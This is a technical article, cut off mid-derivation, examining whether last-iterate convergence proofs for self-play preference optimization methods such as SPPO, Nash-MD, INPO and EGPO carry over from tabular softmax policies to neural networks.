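# Do convergence proofs for self-play preference optimization hold when the policy is a trained neural network?

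## What is the preference game, and why does it matter which policy converges?

Self-play preference optimization is a family of methods for fine-tuning a language model on comparisons between its own responses. It is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people, or a model in their place, pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. The usual pipeline uses these choices to train a reward model, which gives each response y a score r(y). The Bradley-Terry formula then sets the probability that a rater prefers y to y′ at σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ is the logistic function. The language model is then trained to produce high-scoring responses.

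Scores put all responses in a single order, but preferences pooled over many raters may not fit one. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which three equal groups of raters judge three responses. Each group has one firm preference and is otherwise indifferent. The first group prefers response 2 to response 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. When the groups are pooled, each of these preferences wins two comparisons in three, forming a cycle that no assignment of scores can reproduce. If the groups are slightly unequal, a model optimized against a fitted reward gives one response every time, and a tiny shift in group sizes makes it switch to another.

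### The game

Munos and colleagues replaced the score with a two-player game. Each player chooses a policy, here a language model, which assigns a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The first player's payoff is the probability that a rater prefers its response to the opponent's, and the second player's payoff is one minus that probability. A Nash equilibrium of this game is a policy that no other policy beats with probability above 1/2. One always exists, by von Neumann's minimax theorem. When a Bradley-Terry score explains the preferences, the equilibrium is the policy that maximizes that score, as Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) note in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so the game includes the older setting as a special case. Recent papers still use the formulation. *S-SPPO* (2026) adjusts the preference margins by how similar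 in meaning the two responses are, and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the game to image-generating diffusion models.

For a fixed prompt, the preference matrix P has an entry P(y, y′) for each pair of responses, equal to the probability that a rater prefers y to y′. Subtracting 1/2 from every entry gives the centred matrix A = P − 1/2, whose entries change sign when y and y′ are swapped. (Aπ)(y) is the margin by which y beats a response drawn from π, and every policy has margin zero against itself.

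Rock-paper-scissors is the smallest example with a cycle. Let each response beat the next with probability 1/2 + a, for some margin a between 0 and 1/2:

| A | rock | scissors | paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| rock | 0 | a | −a |
| scissors | −a | 0 | a |
| paper | a | −a | 0 |

The three groups of raters above produce this matrix with a = 1/6, up to relabeling the responses. Its only equilibrium gives each response probability 1/3.

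Swamy and colleagues proved that a two-player preference game can be played with one language model instead of two training against each other. Because the game is the same for both players, two copies that start from the same policy and use the same learning rule receive the same feedback and make the same updates. They stay identical, so the second copy is redundant. In each round of self-play, the current policy generates several responses, a judge compares them, and each response's share of wins becomes its reward for updating the policy.

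Progress toward equilibrium needs a yardstick, and the standard one is the duality gap. It adds up how much the best opponent gains against π and how much π loses to its worst opponent. In a symmetric game these are the same number, so the gap comes down to

gap(π) = 2 · max over y of (Aπ)(y),

the form that Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*. It is zero exactly at equilibrium. Take a = 1/2 and a policy that answers rock half the time and scissors and paper a quarter each. Paper's margin against it is 1/2 · (1/2 − 1/4) = 1/8, so the gap is 1/4.

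Most practical versions of the game penalize each player for departing from a reference policy, usually the supervised fine-tuned model. The penalty, subtracted from the player's payoff, is β times the KL divergence of the player's policy from the reference. The KL divergence between two policies is KL(π, π′) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π′(y)), and a larger β penalizes departures more heavily. One motive is that the judge may be reliable only on responses like those it saw in training. *RSPO* (2025) notes that the small judges in common use can be wrong on responses far from the reference policy, which can lead to over-optimization.

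The penalized game has exactly one equilibrium, as Munos and colleagues proved. This regularized equilibrium satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp((Aπ)(y)/β),

an equation with π on both sides. It is generally a different policy from the equilibrium of the original game. With a = 1/2, β = 0.1 and the rock-heavy policy above as reference, solving the equation gives about 0.35 for rock, 0.28 for scissors and 0.37 for paper. The gap of that policy in the original game is about 0.07, well below the reference's 0.25 but not zero. There is also a regularized duality gap, computed with the penalties included, and it vanishes at the regularized equilibrium instead. A theorem about one gap is no theorem about the other.

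### Multiplicative weights moves outward

A standard learning rule for such games is the multiplicative weights update. Each round it multiplies a response's probability by an exponential of its margin and renormalizes:

πₜ₊₁(y) = πₜ(y) · exp(η (Aπₜ)(y)) / Zₜ, with Zₜ = Σ πₜ(y) exp(η (Aπₜ)(y)).

Here η is the step size. This rule is also called mirror descent with a KL distance, because πₜ₊₁ is the policy π that maximizes η times its margin against πₜ, minus KL(π, πₜ). Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) built their algorithm SPPO on this rule in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*. They write it with P in place of A, which gives the same update because the constant 1/2 cancels in the normalization.

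The rule is simplest for a tabular softmax policy, which has a separate logit θ(y) for each prompt and response pair and sets π(y) proportional to exp(θ(y)). Multiplicative weights then adds η (Aπₜ)(y) to each logit. Changing one logit leaves the others unchanged, so the algebra below can treat each response separately.

Suppose the game has an equilibrium π* with full support, meaning that every response has positive probability, as in rock-paper-scissors. No response has a positive margin against π*, and the average of these margins under π* is zero, so all of them must be zero: Aπ* = 0. Turned around, π* has margin zero against every policy. Now compare the distance to π* before and after one update. Substituting the update rule gives

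KL(π*, πₜ₊₁) − KL(π*, πₜ) = log Zₜ − η Σ π*(y) (Aπₜ)(y).

The last sum is the margin of π* against πₜ, which is zero, so the change equals log Zₜ, where Zₜ = Σ πₜ(y) exp(η (Aπₜ)(y)). By Jensen's inequality, the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. The average margin of πₜ against itself is zero, so Zₜ ≥ 1 and the change is never negative. It is zero only if every response has the same margin against πₜ, which happens only when πₜ is an equilibrium. From any other starting point, each update increases the KL distance from the equilibrium.

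In the example, suppose a = 1/2, η = 1, and the starting policy is rock 0.50, scissors 0.25, paper 0.25. Paper does best against this mix, and one update shifts probability toward it, giving roughly rock 0.498, scissors 0.220, paper 0.282. However, the KL distance from the uniform equilibrium rises from 0.0566 to 0.0605.

Repeating these steps makes the policy spiral away from the equilibrium. Close to the equilibrium, the policy turns by about ηa/√3 radians a round while its KL distance grows by a factor of 1 + η²a²/3. At η = 1 and a = 1/2, a full turn takes about 22 rounds and multiplies the distance by about six. At η = 0.1 with the same a, a turn takes about 218 rounds and the distance grows by about a fifth. Smaller steps slow the drift, but it vanishes only in the continuous-time limit, where the policy circles forever at a fixed KL distance. *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant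 Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* (Cheung, 2018) attributes the drift to second-order terms in the step size, which accumulate however small the step is.

Cheung also proved that, for any positive threshold, the spiral keeps at least one probability below it after some finite time, though not always the same one. In a two-player game whose only equilibrium has full support, at least two probabilities keep falling toward zero and recovering forever if the step size is small enough. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, independently found the same outward movement, and their argument also covers decreasing step sizes. For matching pennies, a two-choice relative of the game here, *Hedging in games* (2020) shows that the KL distance after T rounds is at least of order η√T. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021)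 shows that the drift to the boundary also occurs when players sample their strategies, so it does not depend on exact payoffs.

A large KL distance would matter little if the policy were still hard to beat. A small distance guarantees a small gap, because the square of the gap is at most a constant times the KL distance (*When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, 2026). A large distance does not always mean a large gap, but in rock-paper-scissors a policy that has dropped one of the three responses has a gap of at least 2a/3, however it splits probability between the other two. So once the spiral nears the boundary, some opponent always beats the current policy with probability close to 1/2 + a/3 or more, which is 2/3 when a = 1/2.

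None of this is a problem when one response beats all the others, because the equilibrium is then at a corner of the boundary and training should move toward it. In the cases in between, Bailey and Piliouras find that the policy first drops the responses that no equilibrium uses, then drifts among those that remain. Multiplicative weights has trouble only with cyclic preferences, which are the main reason for setting up the game.

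### The average converges anyway

Textbooks nevertheless describe multiplicative weights as converging to equilibrium, and they are right about the average iterate, the mixture π̄ = (π₁ + … + π_T)/T. The identity that produced the drift also proves this. Replace π* by an arbitrary opponent q:

KL(q, πₜ₊₁) − KL(q, πₜ) = log Zₜ − η Σ q(y) (Aπₜ)(y).

The margins lie between −1/2 and 1/2 and average to zero under πₜ, so log Zₜ is at most η²/8 (Hoeffding's lemma). Add up the identity over T rounds. The left side telescopes, and since a KL divergence is never negative, the total margin that q has won along the way cannot exceed KL(q, π₁)/η + Tη/8. Dividing by T turns the total into q's margin against the mixture π̄. If training starts from the uniform policy over n responses, KL(q, π₁) is at most log n, and therefore

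gap(π̄) ≤ 2 log n/(ηT) + η/4.

Setting η = √(8 log n/T) makes the right side √(2 log n/T). For three responses, that is about 0.15 after 100 rounds and 0.015 after 10,000. The theorem in Wu and colleagues has this form, with the step size and the mixture's gap both of order 1/√T.

Both results can hold because the policies err in different directions. A policy that leans toward rock shifts toward paper, then scissors, then rock again. An opponent who beats the rock-heavy policies loses to the scissors-heavy ones, so its gains and losses against the whole mixture nearly cancel. This happens even though each successive policy is further from the centre.

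The step size η has to shrink as the planned number of rounds grows, because with a fixed η the bound never falls below η/4. Cheung leaves open whether the average still reaches equilibrium when η is fixed. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* gives reason to think it can. It analyses a related rule with a fixed step, in which each turn of the spiral adds a constant to the distance and takes time proportional to that distance. The number of turns therefore grows only like the square root of the number of rounds, and the regret per round goes to zero.

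### A laboratory deploys one model

Users get the final weights from training. To serve the average iterate instead, a laboratory would have to keep every checkpoint and draw one at random for each response. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, call this prohibitive in both storage and computation, and Munos and colleagues and Chen and colleagues raise the same objection. Drawing one checkpoint and using it for every response would not work, because other models would then be compared against a single policy away from the equilibrium rather than against the mixture.

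Swamy and colleagues offer a theoretical solution. If the set of available policies is convex, a single policy can reproduce any mixture of them exactly. Tabular policies meet this condition because the logarithms of the averaged probabilities can serve as the new logits. Neural networks of a fixed size are not guaranteed to meet it, and averaging the weights of two checkpoints does not average their output probabilities. A laboratory could train a new network to imitate the mixture, but that would require another training run and introduce another source of error.

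This is why researchers are interested in the last iterate, the policy that exists when training stops. Papers do not always distinguish it from the mixture of all policies produced during training. *RSPO* states without qualification that SPPO converges to the Nash equilibrium, but SPPO's theorem covers only the mixture, and the benchmark results that Wu and colleagues report are for individual fine-tuned models. Several later algorithms do have last-iterate guarantees, mainly from KL regularization toward the reference policy or from a look-ahead step before each update.

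Those guarantees describe an idealized procedure, as do the derivations above. Real training departs from it in five ways:

1. The policy is a neural network, in which all responses share parameters, while the proofs give each response its own logit.
2. Win rates come from a few sampled responses and comparisons, while the update rule calls for the exact value of Aπₜ.
3. The verdicts come from a judge, a model that predicts human preferences with some error; Wu and colleagues use one with 0.4 billion parameters.
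4. Nested methods define the next policy as the solution of an inner minimization problem, and in practice a limited number of gradient steps only approximates it.
5. Training runs for a few rounds, while the bound above needs about 220 to bring the gap below 0.1 with just three responses.

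## What do the tabular proofs establish, and what do they assume?

Six algorithms for the preference game have proofs about the last iterate, all in the same idealized setting. The proofs cover a single prompt, since prompts do not interact in a table, and assume a tabular softmax policy, exact margins Aπ and exact updates.

Five of the six penalize departures from a reference policy, and all five build on the same update of the logits:

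θₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηβ) θₜ + ηβ θ_ref + η Aq.

The first two terms move the logits a fraction ηβ of the way back to the reference. The last is a multiplicative-weights step against an opponent q. The algorithms differ in their choice of opponent and in how they treat the reference:

- Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, take the current policy as the opponent, q = πₜ. This is INPO.
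- Nash-MD, by Munos and colleagues, uses a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference, with weight ηβ on the reference.
- EGPO, by Zhou and colleagues, first takes a trial step and then uses the resulting policy as the opponent.
- Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, use the INPO update with a rescaled step size and periodically replace the reference with the current policy. This is MPO.
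- Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026), in *COMAL*, run the INPO update until it has solved the penalized game, make the solution the new reference and start again.

The sixth, optimistic multiplicative weights (OMWU), has no reference policy. Chen and colleagues analyse it for preference games. Like EGPO, it takes a trial step, but it reuses the previous round's margins for that step, so it computes new margins once per round instead of twice.

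In the table, T is the number of rounds and n is the number of possible responses, which most of the papers write as |Y|. A linear rate means the KL distance to the equilibrium shrinks by at least a fixed factor every round.

| Algorithm | Equilibrium | Rate with exact updates | Iterate | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | regularized | KL ≤ 8/(β²(T + 1)) | last | step size 2/(β(t + 2)) in round t |
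| INPO | regularized | KL ≤ 32C²/(β²(T + 1)) | last | same step sizes; log-ratios to the reference stay within ±B; C = max(Bβ, 1) |
| INPO | regularized | gap of order C/√T | average | same bound B |
| MPO, fixed reference | regularized | linear, factor 1/(1 + ηβ) | last | η ≤ β/L², where L measures how strongly margins respond to the policy |
| MPO, moving reference | original | limit only, no rate | last | exact solution of each penalized game |
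| COMAL, inner loop | regularized | linear, factor 1 − ηβ/2 | last | η ≤ β/(β² + 0.5) |
| COMAL, moving reference | original | limit only, no rate | last | an equilibrium with the same support as the initial policy |
| EGPO | regularized | linear, factor 1 − ηβ | last | η ≤ 1/(β + 2n + 1) |
| EGPO, weak penalty | original | gap ≤ ε after order 1/(ηε) rounds, up to logarithms | last | uniform reference; β = ε/(4 log n) |
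| OMWU | original | linear after a burn-in | last | a full-support equilibrium; η < 1 |

### Why a penalty stops the spiral

Near the centre of rock-paper-scissors, each round of multiplicative weights multiplies the KL distance by 1 + η²a²/3. With a uniform reference, the INPO update changes this factor to (1 − ηβ)² + η²a²/3. The outward drift remains, but the pull toward the reference counters it. For a = 1/2 and η = β = 0.1, the drift adds 0.08 percent a round and the pull removes 2 percent.

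The drift is proportional to η² and the pull to η, so the pull exceeds the drift when the step is small enough. In this example, the step size must be below about 2.1, or below about 0.24 if β falls to 0.01. A weak penalty therefore requires small steps unless the algorithm counteracts the drift, which is the purpose of EGPO's trial step.

### The EGPO proof, line by line

Write π̂ₜ for the trial policy and θ̂ₜ for its logits. One round of EGPO consists of two half-steps, both starting from θₜ:

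θ̂ₜ = (1 − ηβ) θₜ + ηβ θ_ref + η Aπₜ

θₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηβ) θₜ + ηβ θ_ref + η Aπ̂ₜ

The proof tracks the KL distance from the regularized equilibrium π_β, whose logits are θ_β. Each line is followed by the idealizations it uses, in italics.

1. In logit form the equilibrium equation is θ_β = θ_ref + Aπ_β/β, up to a constant that does not affect the policy. *Separate logits: the table can represent π_β, whatever it is.*

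2. Use this equation to eliminate θ_ref from the second half-step:

   θₜ₊₁ − (1 − ηβ) θₜ − ηβ θ_β = η A(π̂ₜ − π_β).

   *Separate logits, exact margins, exact update.*

3. Multiply both sides by π̂ₜ(y) − π_β(y) and sum over responses. The right side vanishes, because A(y, y′) = −A(y′, y) and so Σ v(y)(Av)(y) = 0 for every vector v. *Exact margins: any error in them would remain on the right, and Zhou and colleagues carry it through their full theorem as a noise term.*

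4. Log-probabilities equal logits up to a constant, so the left side turns into KL distances:

   KL(π_β, πₜ₊₁) = (1 − ηβ) KL(π_β, πₜ) − (1 − ηβ) KL(π̂ₜ, πₜ) − ηβ KL(π̂ₜ, π_β) − KL(πₜ₊₁, π̂ₜ) + M,

   where M = Σ (θₜ₊₁(y) − θ̂ₜ(y)) (πₜ₊₁(y) − π̂ₜ(y)). *None: this is algebra.*

5. Only M can push the distance up. The two half-steps differ only in their margins, so θₜ₊₁ − θ̂ₜ = η A(π̂ₜ − πₜ), which is small when the trial step is short. Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the squared difference between two policies by twice their KL divergence, then gives

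   M ≤ ηn [KL(πₜ₊₁, π̂ₜ) + KL(π̂ₜ, πₜ)].

   *Separate logits, exact margins, exact update.*

6. If η(β + n) ≤ 1, the negative terms in line 4 outweigh M. What remains is KL(π_β, πₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − ηβ) KL(π_β, πₜ). *None.*

The theorem limits the step size to η ≤ 1/(β + 2n + 1), which is stricter than line 6 requires. The second n extends the result to the trial policies, and the 1 allows for noise.

Without a trial step, the same algebra leaves only the term with the factor ηβ to offset the increase, so the step size must shrink in proportion to β, as the conditions for MPO and COMAL require.

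### How many rounds the bounds require

Under EGPO's theorem, the number of rounds needed to guarantee that the KL distance falls to a thousandth of its starting value grows with the number of possible responses. With β = 0.1 and ten responses, the largest allowed step size is 1/21.1, or about 0.047. Each round then multiplies the distance by at most 0.9953, so the reduction takes at most about 1,450 rounds. With a million responses, the largest step size is about 5 · 10⁻⁷, and the bound rises to about 140 million rounds. A million is few for a language model, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens already allows 2.5 billion two-token responses.

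This dependence on n is an artifact of the proof. In line 5, Zhou and colleagues bound the effect of P by n, the largest possible row sum. The largest entry would suffice for the inequality, and it is at most 1 because the entries are probabilities. Replacing n with 1 changes the condition to η ≤ 1/(β + 3), and the thousandfold reduction then takes about 210 rounds for any number of responses.

For MPO, L = 1/2 suffices, which allows η = 4β. The bounds for Nash-MD and INPO do not depend on the starting distance, so the table gives the number of rounds they need to guarantee a distance of 0.001, which is a thousandfold reduction if the starting distance is 1. If the algorithm starts from the reference policy, the distance cannot exceed 1/(2β), which is 5 here.

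| Bound, with β = 0.1 | 10 responses | 1 million responses |
|---|---|---|
| EGPO, as stated | 1,450 | 140 million |
| EGPO, with 1 in place of n | 210 | 210 |
| MPO, fixed reference | 180 | 180 |
| COMAL, inner loop | 700 | 700 |
| Nash-MD, shrinking steps | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| INPO, shrinking steps, C = 1 | 3.2 million | 3.2 million |

These counts are upper bounds, so they do not predict how long training takes or which algorithm is faster. MPO with a fixed reference, COMAL's inner loop and INPO perform the same update and differ only in their step sizes, yet their counts range from 180 to 3.2 million. Even a good bound can be loose. In rock-paper-scissors with a = 1/2 and a uniform reference, EGPO's theorem gives about 490 rounds at its largest step size, but the update actually needs about 230 near the equilibrium.

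The formulas are more useful for showing how the required number of rounds changes with β. At β = 0.01, MPO's bound rises to about 17,000 rounds, because its step size must shrink along with β. EGPO's bound, with 1 in place of n, rises only to about 2,100. Simulations by Zhou and colleagues, with ten responses and exact updates, fit this pattern. EGPO's lead over the other methods was largest at β = 0.01, and for larger β the INPO update performed about as well as EGPO. They found INPO's performance notable because they credited its update with only an average-iterate guarantee. However, the theorems for MPO and COMAL's inner loop show that the INPO update's last iterate also converges linearly.

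Nash-MD's bound has a different weakness. Munos and colleagues prove that each round satisfies

KL(π_β, πₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − ηβ) KL(π_β, πₜ) + 2η².

The number of responses does not appear in the bound, but with a constant step size the added terms add up to a residue of 2η/β. At the step size EGPO uses for ten responses, the first term falls a thousandfold in the same 1,450 rounds, but the residue is 0.95, so the bound is almost uninformative. At η = 0.001 the residue is 0.02, but the first term takes 69,000 rounds to fall as far. Reducing the residue to 0.001 requires η = 0.00005 and about 1.4 million rounds, which is why Munos and colleagues let the step size shrink instead.

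Some of the remaining error is real, because Nash-MD with a constant step size has a slightly wrong fixed point. Setting θₜ₊₁ = θₜ in the update shows that, at this point, the opponent q is the regularized equilibrium for a penalty of β/(1 − ηβ) instead of β. At η = 0.047, the penalty is 0.1005 instead of 0.1, a far smaller error than the bound allows. Nash-MD did level off above zero in the simulations of Zhou and colleagues, but they fixed the reference's weight in the mixture at 0.125, which by the same calculation corresponds to a penalty 14 percent too large.

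### INPO's assumption about its own path

The INPO theorem assumes that every policy visited during training stays near the reference, meaning |log(π(y)/π_ref(y))| ≤ B for all responses y. Zhou and colleagues object that Zhang and colleagues never verify this or give a value for B, and that doing so is not straightforward.

In the tabular setting, though, a short argument settles it. Let dₜ = θₜ − θ_ref. The INPO update then reads

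dₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηβ) dₜ + ηβ · (Aπₜ/β),

so dₜ₊₁ is a weighted average of dₜ and a vector with entries between −1/(2β) and 1/(2β). Training starts at the reference, where d is zero, so as long as ηβ ≤ 1 no entry of d can leave this interval. After normalization the log-ratios are at most 1/β in size. The assumption therefore holds with B = 1/β, which makes C = 1.

The bound still allows the policy to move far from the reference. With β = 0.1, a response can become e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as under the reference. The argument also assumes that each response has its own logit and that every round's update is exact. It gives no value of B for a neural network, in which an update aimed at one response also changes the logits of the others.

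### Three routes to the original equilibrium

The regularized equilibrium can lose to some other policy more than half the time, so several of the papers aim for the equilibrium of the original game. One way to approximate it is to use a weak penalty. With a uniform reference, the original gap exceeds the regularized gap by at most 2β log n. Zhou and colleagues choose β so that this excess is at most half the permitted gap ε, and run EGPO until the regularized gap is below the other half. For ten responses and a gap of 0.1, the constants in their proof give a bound of about 26,000 rounds, compared with about 460 for the average iterate of multiplicative weights.

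A language model reference is not uniform, and the penalty can then produce a much larger gap. The equilibrium equation implies that (Aπ_β)(y) ≤ β log(1/π_ref(y)). If the reference gives some response a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, which is ordinary for a long text, the bound allows a gap of up to 200β. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 would then require a β of at most 0.0005.

COMAL and MPO keep the penalty but move the reference. Let π_new be the equilibrium of the game penalized toward π_old, so that

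π_new(y) = π_old(y) · exp((Aπ_new)(y)/β) / Z.

This looks like a multiplicative-weights update with step size 1/β, except that the margins are those against the new policy instead of the old one. For an equilibrium π* of the original game, the change in distance is

KL(π*, π_new) − KL(π*, π_old) = log Z − (1/β) Σ π*(y) (Aπ_new)(y).

The sum is the margin of π* against π_new, which is never negative. Since π_new has margin zero against itself, log Z equals −KL(π_new, π_old). This is at most zero, so each change of reference brings the policy closer to π*, for any β. In ordinary multiplicative weights, log Z is at least zero and pushes the policy away from π*. EGPO and OMWU approximate the update to π_new with less computation. They take a trial step to estimate the new policy, so that the update can use margins close to those against it.

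The moving-reference theorems prove convergence in the limit but give no rate. Chen and colleagues list MPO as needing order 1/δ² rounds to reach a gap of δ in the original game, but Wang and colleagues' theorem for that game contains no rate. Wang and colleagues also note that it is hard in practice to tell when the policy has solved the penalized game, so they replace the reference after a fixed number of steps. Both papers have versions of their theorems for approximate solutions.

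Liu and colleagues also assume that some equilibrium has the same support as the initial policy. A softmax policy gives every response nonzero probability, so this equilibrium must too. Chen and colleagues assume the same full-support condition for OMWU.

### What OMWU requires, and how slow it can be

OMWU reaches the original equilibrium at a linear rate without a penalty. Near the centre of rock-paper-scissors, its trial step changes the factor multiplying the KL distance each round from 1 + η²a²/3 to about 1 − η²a²/3, so the distance shrinks instead of growing. With a = η = 1/2, it falls a thousandfold in about 320 rounds.

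The theorem of Chen and colleagues requires every response to have positive probability in some equilibrium. This is equivalent to requiring one equilibrium with full support, because mixtures of equilibria are also equilibria. Unlike an earlier analysis by Wei and colleagues (2020), the theorem does not require the equilibrium to be unique. The full-support condition is still demanding because it fails if any response loses to the equilibrium mixture, for example when one response beats all the others. For a language model, the condition requires that no string of gibberish lose to the equilibrium mixture.

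Random games rarely have a full-support equilibrium either. Such an equilibrium π must solve Aπ = 0, where A is the matrix of preference margins. If the number of responses is even and the preferences are drawn at random, this equation almost surely has no nonzero solution. If the number of responses n is odd, a nonzero solution exists, but its entries must all have the same sign. This happens with probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ if each margin is independently as likely to be positive as negative, which is one game in 1,024 for eleven responses.

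When the condition holds, the linear rate begins only after a burn-in. Chen and colleagues show that a slightly adjusted KL distance to the equilibrium falls from the start, but it may barely move at first. If the policy starts near a corner, it circles close to the boundary, and the steady decline begins only after the tiny probabilities of some responses have grown again. Chen and colleagues' bound on the length of the burn-in contains the factor n²/ε⁶, where ε now stands for the smallest probability in the equilibrium. Since ε is at most 1/n, this factor is at least n⁸, or 10⁸ for ten responses. Wei and colleagues' bound contains n^(4/ε) instead, which is 10⁴⁰ for ten responses that are equally likely at the equilibrium.

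The linear rate applies to a fixed game, and both the rate and the burn-in depend on that game. It is therefore compatible with a negative result from 2024. According to Chen and colleagues, Cai and colleagues showed that the last iterate of OMWU, and of a broad class of related algorithms, can converge arbitrarily slowly even with two actions per player. This rules out a speed that holds for all games, so for any number of rounds set in advance, some game needs more.

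Rock-paper-scissors with unequal margins shows how convergence can slow down. Suppose the margin of scissors over paper falls from 1/2 to 1/200 while the other two margins stay at 1/2. The equilibrium still has full support, but rock's probability in it drops to about 0.5 percent. At η = 1/2, reducing the error a thousandfold near the equilibrium takes about 22,000 rounds instead of 320. The number of rounds grows without bound as the scissors-paper margin shrinks toward zero, although convergence is linear in every such game.

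The two-action example probably lies outside the preference setting. In a preference game with two responses, either they tie and every policy is an equilibrium, or one is preferred and the only equilibrium is to always give that response, so the full-support condition fails.

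## Does convergence survive when the policy is a neural network?

The tabular proofs let every logit move on its own, but a language model computes all its logits from the same weights. Write z for the vector of logits, θ for the weights, and J for the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each logit with respect to each weight. Suppose a loss has gradient g with respect to the logits. By the chain rule, its gradient with respect to the weights is Jᵀg. A gradient step of size η moves the weights by −ηJᵀg and therefore, for small steps, moves the logits by

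−η JJᵀg.

When each response has its own logit, the weights are the logits, so JJᵀ is the identity. In a neural network, entry (y, y′) of JJᵀ measures how much an update to the logit of y′ also changes the logit of y. For instance, the logits of two paraphrases of the same answer will usually rise and fall together.

EGPO illustrates the difference. Zhou and colleagues implement each of its half-steps as one gradient step on a version of the identity preference optimization (IPO) loss. This loss is a squared error, which vanishes when the policy's log-ratios to the reference match the margins divided by β. They draw the pairs of responses for this loss uniformly. With separate logits, the gradient is then proportional to the residual

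r = z − z_ref − Aq/β, minus its mean,

where q is the opponent, and a suitable step size reproduces the tabular update exactly. With shared weights, the same step moves the logits by −ηβ JJᵀr.

Training with separate logits stops only when r = 0, which is the equilibrium condition, whereas training with shared weights stops whenever Jᵀr = 0. J has one row per response and one column per weight. Because a language model has far more possible responses than weights, many nonzero residuals satisfy Jᵀr = 0.

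The third line of the EGPO proof also fails. It relies on Σ v(y)(Av)(y) = 0 for every vector v, but with shared weights the corresponding sum is Σ v(y)(JJᵀAv)(y), which can be positive or negative.

### A network with no equilibrium to find

The following example does not come from the literature. Take rock-paper-scissors with a = 1/2 and a network with a single weight θ, which gives rock, scissors and paper the logits (θ, 3, −θ). Three of its policies are:

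| θ | rock | scissors | paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.953 | 0.047 | 0.000 |
| 0 | 0.045 | 0.909 | 0.045 |
| −6 | 0.000 | 0.047 | 0.953 |

The policy at 6 beats the policy at 0, which beats the policy at −6, which beats the policy at 6, each time with probability about 0.91.

No other value of θ escapes defeat. Let x = exp(θ), x′ = exp(θ′) and c = exp(3). Multiplying out the payoffs shows that θ′ beats θ exactly when

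(x′ − x) · (c(1 + xx′) − x − x′) > 0.

If x′ is slightly larger than x, both factors are positive, because c(1 + x²) exceeds 2x for every x. Every policy in the class therefore loses to one with a slightly larger θ. No θ gives the three equal logits required for the game's equilibrium, and the smallest duality gap in the class is about 0.33.

Self-play by gradient steps raises θ indefinitely. If θ starts at −6, it passes 0 and reaches 6. With small steps, each new policy beats the one just before it, so a developer who compared each checkpoint only with its predecessor would see steady improvement. Yet the policy at 6 loses to the initial policy 91 percent of the time. An equal mixture of the three policies in the table has a gap of only 0.002, so a mixture can come close to equilibrium even though no single value of θ does.

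Large networks are far more flexible than this one, but a convergence theorem for neural policies still needs either an assumption that excludes such cases or an error term that accounts for them.

### Self-play policy gradient

*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello et al., 2025) proves a last-iterate convergence theorem that does not require separate logits. The theorem applies to self-play policy gradient. In each round, this algorithm freezes a copy of the current policy as the opponent, then takes one gradient step to reduce the sum of the opponent's win rate and β times the KL divergence from the reference policy.

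To estimate the gradient, the algorithm draws two responses y and y′ from the current policy and asks the judge to compare them. Let p be 1 if y wins and 0 otherwise, and let ℓ(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). The estimate is

(∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y′)) · [1/2 − p + β(ℓ(y) − ℓ(y′))].

This is an existing algorithm, Online IPO, which fits ℓ(y) − ℓ(y′) to the target (p − 1/2)/β by least squares. Differentiating the squared error gives the expression above times 2/β. Calandriello and colleagues showed in 2024 that the two gradients agree on average. Tiapkin and colleagues point out that they also agree on each sample, apart from scaling and the clipping of extreme values. Unlike EGPO, Online IPO draws its pairs from the policy itself, which affects stability.

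The theorem measures progress by suboptimality, which is half the regularized duality gap. It rests on five assumptions:

- **A1.** A small change in the weights causes a small change in the policy: the L1 distance between two policies is at most G times the distance between their weights.
- **A2.** The gradient changes gradually, at a rate of at most L.
- **A3.** The squared length of the gradient, plus an error ε, is at least 2m times the suboptimality. This is an approximate Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality. When ε is zero, training can come to rest only at equilibrium.
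- **A4.** If the algorithm corrects the policy after a step, the correction does not increase suboptimality.
- **A5.** The sampled gradients have little bias, and larger batches reduce their noise.

A3 is the hardest condition to satisfy. In the one-weight example, the gradient approaches zero as θ grows, even though the policy approaches "always rock", which is far from equilibrium. A3 can then hold only with an error ε too large for the theorem to give a useful guarantee.

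Even with separate logits, A3 fails unless the policy is corrected, because the gradient also shrinks when a response becomes very unlikely. Tiapkin and colleagues use a correction that A4 permits. After each step, it raises any probability below a floor to that floor and takes the difference from the response whose probability is highest relative to a fixed policy. This requires a list of all responses and their probabilities, which is not available for a language model.

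They also verify the assumptions for a broader family of policies that satisfies Fisher non-degeneracy. The Fisher information matrix F is the average of ∇log π(y) ∇log π(y)ᵀ over responses, and it measures how strongly each direction in weight space affects the policy. Non-degeneracy means the smallest eigenvalue of F stays above a positive constant. The family must also be compatible, meaning that linear combinations of the components of ∇log π(y) can approximate how much better each response is than average. Any approximation error contributes to ε.

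With exact gradients, a step size of 1/(2L), and the further condition βm ≥ G², suboptimality shrinks by a factor of 1 − m/(4L) each round until it reaches a floor of at most 3ε/(2m). A version of this result for sampled comparisons holds with high probability if batch sizes grow during training.

### The moving best response

The condition βm ≥ G² arises because the opponent changes along with the policy. Suboptimality is the gap between the policy's loss against the current opponent and the lowest loss any policy could achieve against that opponent. Each update replaces the opponent, which changes both losses.

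Let S be the suboptimality and g the exact gradient. Against the frozen opponent, a small step lowers the loss by about η‖g‖². Replacing that opponent with the new policy can then increase the suboptimality by up to half the product of two distances:

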